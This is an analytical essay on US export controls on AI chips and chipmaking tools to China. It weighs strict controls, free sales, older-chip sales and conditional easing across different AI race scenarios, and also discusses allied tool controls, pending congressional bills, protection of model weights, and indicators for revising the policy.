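Simulations are another way to study how governments and companies respond to a chip control. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the companies, governments and other groups that a policy affects, and gave each model public records of how its actor had behaved. The models could message each other and propose joint action. The paper's running example is the October 2022 chip rule. In the historical record, chipmakers responded by lobbying for different thresholds, and China responded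 with its own controls.

Even a simulation in which American and Chinese actors never cooperated would be weak evidence about agreements on AI. The benchmark by Le and colleagues compares predictions with what happened, and there is no record of what would have happened without the 2022 controls, so this method cannot show whether the controls prevented cooperation. The models may also be repeating training data about the years after 2022, which the researchers can leave out of the prompts but cannot remove from the models. The benchmark mainly scores predictions of whether a policy passes, whom it affects and whether it helps or harms them. Splitting the work among separate actors did not produce better predictions than using a single model trained on the records.

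American and Chinese interests also conflict directly over chip rules. Two governments that disagree about chips may still agree on other AI issues, as Biden and Xi did in 2024 when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What chips have bought

The United States has eased technology controls in exchange for access to rare earths and a trade truce. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced a deal in which China received chips in return for a commitment on AI safety.

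The United States missed an obvious opportunity when Trump allowed H200 sales to China in December 2025. He asked for a quarter of the revenue but announced no Chinese commitment on AI in return. Washington later cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Stan. Together they could have bought about 750,000, equal to more than a quarter of all the compute in ChinaTalk's count. But very few had arrived by July, and Chinese customs was still blocking them in September, so Beijing probably wouldn't have made a concession on AI safety to get them.

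Chatham House argues that chips are not a lasting chokepoint because smuggling is widespread, better algorithms reduce the need for hardware, and countries also compete on how widely they use AI. It cites DeepSeek's models and Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 Pro phone as examples of Chinese companies working around American restrictions. It recommends several layers of control instead, including checks on who can use advanced models through the cloud.

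Chips may still be useful in a negotiation despite these arguments. A good can be worth trading even if the buyer will be able to make it in ten years. If the controls will lose their effect anyway, Washington has a reason to trade them soon. Smuggling and better algorithms reduce what China would concede for chips, but Chinese companies were still hurrying to rent Nvidia chips abroad in November 2026.

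Chatham House makes a stronger point about American inconsistency, although it applies it to allies rather than to China. Washington banned the H20 and reversed the ban within three months, and Congress has been trying to tighten the controls while the president loosens them. Beijing has little reason to accept permanent inspections in return for a license that this administration or the next might cancel. It may also expect to get the chips without inspections if it waits.

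Beijing probably wants high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines more than the H200, because they would help China make its own chips. They are also the riskiest goods to trade. A factory can use a lithography machine for many years, so the United States could not withdraw its concession if China stopped admitting inspectors.

Rented compute would suit such a deal better, because the owner can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. BIS could, for example, renew a Chinese developer's license each year only if outside evaluators had tested its models. Because the November rule lets BIS refuse these licenses, granting them would be worth something to Beijing. But a developer that depended on renewal would have good reason to keep buying Huawei chips as insurance, and inspectors would have to find those too.

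## How different versions of the policy perform under different assumptions

"Export controls" is a name for several policies, and a person can sensibly support one and oppose another. Four of them cover most of the debate:

- **Strict controls.** The United States and its allies withhold both advanced chips and chipmaking tools. Amodei and many members of Congress want something close to this.
- **Free chip sales with strict tool controls.** This is Thompson's proposal.
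- **Older chips.** Chinese companies may buy chips about a generation behind the best, as under the H200 rule, while tool controls stay in place.
- **Conditional easing.** Washington keeps strict controls but offers to relax them if China accepts limits on AI that inspectors can verify, as in Belfield's plan.

All four begin with controls on tools, so they differ mainly over chips.

### Selling chips a generation behind

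The H200 rule is a compromise. Chinese developers get a chip good enough to keep them writing software for Nvidia, and Huawei loses some customers, while American companies keep the newer Blackwell chips for themselves. But the number of chips sold matters more than their generation. A Blackwell B200 has a little over twice the processing performance of an H200, so a Chinese company can compensate by buying a little over twice as many H200s, though it pays more for electricity and networking, and very large training runs become harder to manage.

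Critics of the H200 decision have focused on that number. The Council on Foreign Relations warned about three million chips in a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) announced the release of licensing records in November. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies sought permission to send 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS approved 879,868. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Both are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some approved buyers were added to that list only after BIS had cleared their licenses.

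If every approved chip matched an H200 and all of them arrived at once, Chinese companies would have almost a third more compute, by ChinaTalk's count. Under the lag formula, that would bring them 1 to 2.5 months closer to the frontier, depending on how fast effective compute grows. All 3.4 million chips would bring them 3 to 7 months closer, though they could hardly have paid for that many.

The policy has had little effect in either direction. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Beijing held up deliveries and that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under license. Few H200s therefore reached Chinese developers, and they did little to keep them on Nvidia's software. Supporters can say that nobody has really tried the policy, though critics can answer that Beijing decides whether it works.

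### When arriving first does not end the danger

Many arguments for a lead assume that the race is over once somebody wins. Gan also assumes this in the main scenario, where the winner may take some defensive action that ends the race. In an alternative ending, the follower keeps going until it has built the same systems, with the same risks.

A pause by the leader helps much more if the first arrival ends the danger. In that case, pausing for 12 months to work on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent. Otherwise, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99 percent to 94 percent, because the follower still has to pass through the most dangerous stage, and Gan assumes that it learns about safety half as fast as the leader. These percentages come from illustrative inputs, so the difference between the two cases is more informative than any single figure.

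In the alternative ending, the follower's own safety matters most. The 94 percent risk falls to 62 percent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader, and to 47 percent if it instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Chip controls do neither, but they might still help by giving a slower follower more time to learn, an effect Gan doesn't calculate. Even a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 79 percent risk, compared with 7 percent if the first arrival ends the danger. An agreement for this kind of race would therefore have to cover safety research as well as limits on capability.

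### Regret in four races

Nobody knows which race is under way, so it is useful to ask how costly each policy would be if its assumptions turned out to be wrong. The regret of a policy is how much worse it does than the best policy for that race:

regret = value of the best policy in that race − value of the chosen policy

The table scores regret from 0 (the best policy, or tied for best) to 3 (much worse than the best). The scores are the author's judgments, from the point of view of someone who wants the United States to stay ahead but also to avoid an AI catastrophe.

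| Policy | Near, compute-bound, decisive lead | Near, driven by diffusion | Slow, with rapid indigenization | Danger continues after first arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 0: largest lead when it counts | 1: similar models, but fewer copies in China | 2: gives Huawei a protected market | 2: slows the follower without making it safer |
| Free chip sales, strict tool controls | 3: ends the rival's shortage | 2: adds chips to copied methods | 0: competes with Huawei and limits its factories | 3: speeds up the follower |
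| Older chips | 2: costs months of lead | 1: changes little | 1: takes some of Huawei's customers | 2: speeds up the follower somewhat |
| Conditional easing, Beijing accepts | 1: gives up part of a valuable lead | 0: limits a race that nobody can win for long | 1: works only while inspections keep up | 0: can make both countries' AI safer |
| Conditional easing, Beijing refuses | 1: loses time in talks | 1: as strict controls | 2: as strict controls | 2: as strict controls |

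The good score for an agreement in a diffusion-driven race is based partly on Gan. In Gan, the agreement holds until month 18.9 if diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, but only until month 2.5 if it supplies 41 percent and the starting lag is the same.

Conditional easing also scores 1 when Beijing refuses in the near, compute-bound race, because governments tend to hold back new measures while they negotiate. Beijing's refusal would do less harm if Washington kept tightening controls during negotiations, but then Beijing might leave the talks.

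Unrestricted chip sales are the worst choice in three of the four races. Selling older chips is never the best or worst choice, which may explain why it appeals to a government that cannot agree on which race it is in. Strict controls are the worst choice only in the slow race. Conditional easing never scores above 1 if Beijing accepts the conditions, and otherwise does about as well as strict controls.

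Treating the scores as quantities shows how confident someone must be that the race will be slow to prefer a looser policy to strict controls. Selling older chips beats strict controls only if the slow race is more than twice as likely as the near, compute-bound one. Free chip sales beat strict controls only if the slow race has a probability above about 45 percent, assuming the other three races are equally likely.

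The value of conditional easing depends mostly on how likely Beijing is to accept the offer. If all four races are equally likely, the offer is better than unconditional strictness when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. If the near, compute-bound race has a 50 percent probability and the other three split the rest equally, the chance of acceptance must be above 75 percent. If that race's probability is above 57 percent, the offer is not worth making even if Beijing is certain to accept. Anyone sure of Amodei's premises would reach roughly this last conclusion.

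### Which scores would change the ranking

The case for selling chips depends almost entirely on the slow race, where free sales score 0 on the assumption that they take customers from Huawei. But if Beijing makes companies buy Chinese chips wherever it can, as FDD predicts, foreign sales only supply the chips that Huawei cannot. China then gets more compute and builds its own industry just as quickly. Strict controls would score 0 in the slow race and free sales perhaps 2, and neither free sales nor sales of older chips would do better than strict controls in any of the four races.

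Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200 is some evidence for that, although it might have behaved differently if it still trusted the United States to keep selling.

The score for older chips in the near, compute-bound race depends on how many of them BIS approves for sale. A firm limit well below 880,000 chips would shorten the lead by only a few weeks, and the score might be 1. Without a firm limit, the score could approach 3, the score for unrestricted sales.

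When the danger continues after the first arrival, strict controls could also do better than 2 if a slower follower used the extra time to learn about safety, or worse if a follower afraid of losing cut its precautions to catch up. Some of the race models predict the second response for very hostile rivals. There is no data to show which response is more likely, and that question matters more to the comparison than another estimate of how many chips have been smuggled.

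### What tool controls need from allies

All four policies rely on tool controls, and the United States doesn't make the most important tools, so allied governments have to stop sales of new machines. They also have to limit spare parts and service for machines China already owns, and keep lenses and other components from Chinese toolmakers.

The Netherlands began requiring licenses for ASML's newest immersion DUV machines in September 2023 and extended the requirement to two older models a year later. (Immersion machines, the most advanced kind of DUV, project light through a thin layer of water to print finer patterns.) Japan began requiring licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Both governments acted after American pressure, but China could still buy a good deal of useful equipment under their rules.

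South Korea matters mostly for memory chips. It has not adopted comparable controls, so the United States relies on the foreign direct product rule to stop Samsung and SK Hynix from selling high-bandwidth memory to China. Both companies also run large memory factories in China. In 2025 the United States withdrew their standing permission to equip those factories with American tools and replaced it with yearly approvals. That gives the United States leverage over the companies, but also gives the South Korean government a reason to avoid a wider dispute with either the United States or China.

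The Dutch are now resisting further controls. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk from a proposed American law at up to $9 billion. The Dutch government insists that each country should decide on its own exports, and members of parliament back it, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). In early December the parliament wrote to the US Congress, arguing that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

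ASML similarly argues that a blockade would speed up China's own toolmaking. It has an obvious interest in saying so, and the argument is weakest for ASML's own product, because China would want to build its own lithography machines even if ASML kept selling.

### The bills before Congress

The MATCH Act, which worries the Dutch, is one of three export-control bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defense bill. Beijing was already denouncing the plan in July, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the Asia provisions in the two versions.

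Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on December 3. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying he had not previously signaled support. Congress had not passed the bill by December 5. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, thinks all three measures are likely to pass by the end of the year. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, though negotiators can still change what is in this year's.

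Faisal describes the main terms:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers; give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
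| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of tools from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron; give allies 150 days to align their own controls |

The MATCH Act would change the most. McGuire says it would ban exports of every ASML immersion DUV machine to China. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) adds that it covers support for machines already delivered. If allies did not act within 150 days, the United States could apply its own controls to their equipment. It is able to do this because ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources made in San Diego. But doing so gives European and Japanese companies a reason to design American parts out of their products, as European satellite makers once did.

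Grunewald estimates that a ban on new machines would not affect Chinese AI models until around the end of 2031. Limits on servicing could work much sooner, because a lithography machine without spare parts gradually stops producing good chips. But negotiators dropped an outright ban on servicing restricted tools, and ASML would instead need American permission. The law's effect before 2030 will therefore depend heavily on how often BIS grants it.

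The AI Overwatch Act would make part of the present policy harder to reverse, because only Congress can repeal a law, while BIS can withdraw its November rule on overseas data centers at any time. Nanos and colleagues also expect the Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that would extend export control law to the remote use of chips. The November rule covers only the chips themselves.

Neither the rule nor the ban on Blackwell sales amounts to fully strict controls. The H200 would remain available case by case, subject to a veto by Congress. McGuire points out that sellers also need no license to supply Chinese-owned firms inside the United States, such as Aivres, an affiliate of the blacklisted server maker Inspur. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. They believe the United States is the largest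 source of smuggled chips.

The bills would both help and hinder conditional easing. Chip tracking would help inspectors verify an agreement, and Nvidia already says it will require many cloud companies outside the United States to install tracking software. But an 18-month ban would run until about mid-2028. Unless the final text lets the president end it early in return for inspections, he could not offer China Blackwell chips during what may be the most important years. Some members of Congress would consider that an advantage. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats pressed Trump in September over his dealings with Xi.

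### Guarding algorithms and model weights

Chip controls do least to preserve a lead when the follower makes most of its progress by copying. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments should not give up safety rules to gain speed, because fast copying erases the advantage within months while the lost safety does not come back. The paper relies partly on a performance gap that shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months, but such percentages are little guide to how many months the follower is behind. The argument still works for any short lead, though it does not rule out making copying harder instead.

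A rival country that steals a model's weights has the whole model immediately, however few chips it owns, but it needs chips to run many copies of it. Better security therefore protects a lead in model quality, while chip controls protect a lead in the number of copies a country can run. If either fails, the other still has some value.

In Gan's main scenario, halving diffusion lowers the risk of catastrophe from 29 percent to 25, even if the leader pauses no longer than before. The two hardware restrictions lower it only to 28. All three measures help more if the leader uses the extra time to pause longer. But halving diffusion would be very hard, because security can make distillation and theft more difficult but can't stop researchers from changing jobs or reading published papers.

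The federal government has done little about this so far. In October a bipartisan group of lawmakers proposed having the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance on preventing distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Guidance would mostly help smaller companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI already have strong commercial reasons to stop rivals from training on their models. Protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service, however, is expensive and slows down a company's own researchers, so a company racing its competitors will probably spend too little on it unless the government requires or pays for more.

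Secrecy becomes harmful if it covers safety research. If the danger continues after the first developer reaches advanced AI, the United States benefits when Chinese developers adopt its safety methods. A sensible policy would therefore guard model weights and methods for building more capable models, while publishing methods for controlling them. These two kinds of methods are not always easy to separate. Training on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research but also made models much more useful.

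### Signals for revising the policy

Some facts that distinguish the four races will become clearer within a year or two, and a government can decide in advance which of those facts would change its mind. The thresholds below are again the author's judgments.

| Signal | Late 2026 | Reading that should prompt a change | Direction of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's yearly output with Chinese HBM | About 120,000 H100e | Well over 350,000 in 2027 | Trade chip controls sooner; tighten controls on memory tools |
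| Share of CXMT's HBM3E that works | 20–30 percent | 50 percent or more | The same |
| Chinese purchases of permitted American chips | Very few H200s | Large orders that Chinese customs lets through | Consider limited sales if powerful AI looks distant |
| China's lag in AI models | Four to eight months | More than nine months by the end of 2027 | Keep strict controls and protect against distillation |
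| Beijing's position on inspections | No public offer | Agreement to inspections of even a few data centers | Offer limited, reversible access to compute |

Chinese memory output is the most useful signal because it limits how many AI chips China can make without foreign parts. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei's output with Chinese memory roughly triples each year until 2028, which would put it near 350,000 H100e in 2027. If output were twice that, break-even would come sooner and the chip controls would lose bargaining value faster. The share of CXMT's memory chips that work gives an earlier warning. If it rose from 25 to 50 percent, the same factories would produce twice as much usable memory.

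A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because tighter limits on rented chips and better defenses against distillation arrived together.

Public data on most of these signals is poor. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) describes the China AI Power Report Act, a bill introduced in August that would require a yearly American assessment of China's AI chips, factories, tools, data centers and models. The first report would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and the requirement would last three years. Yearly reports are frequent enough to follow memory factories, which take more than a year to build, but too infrequent to follow a sudden acceleration in AI research, which could turn a slow race into a near one between reports.
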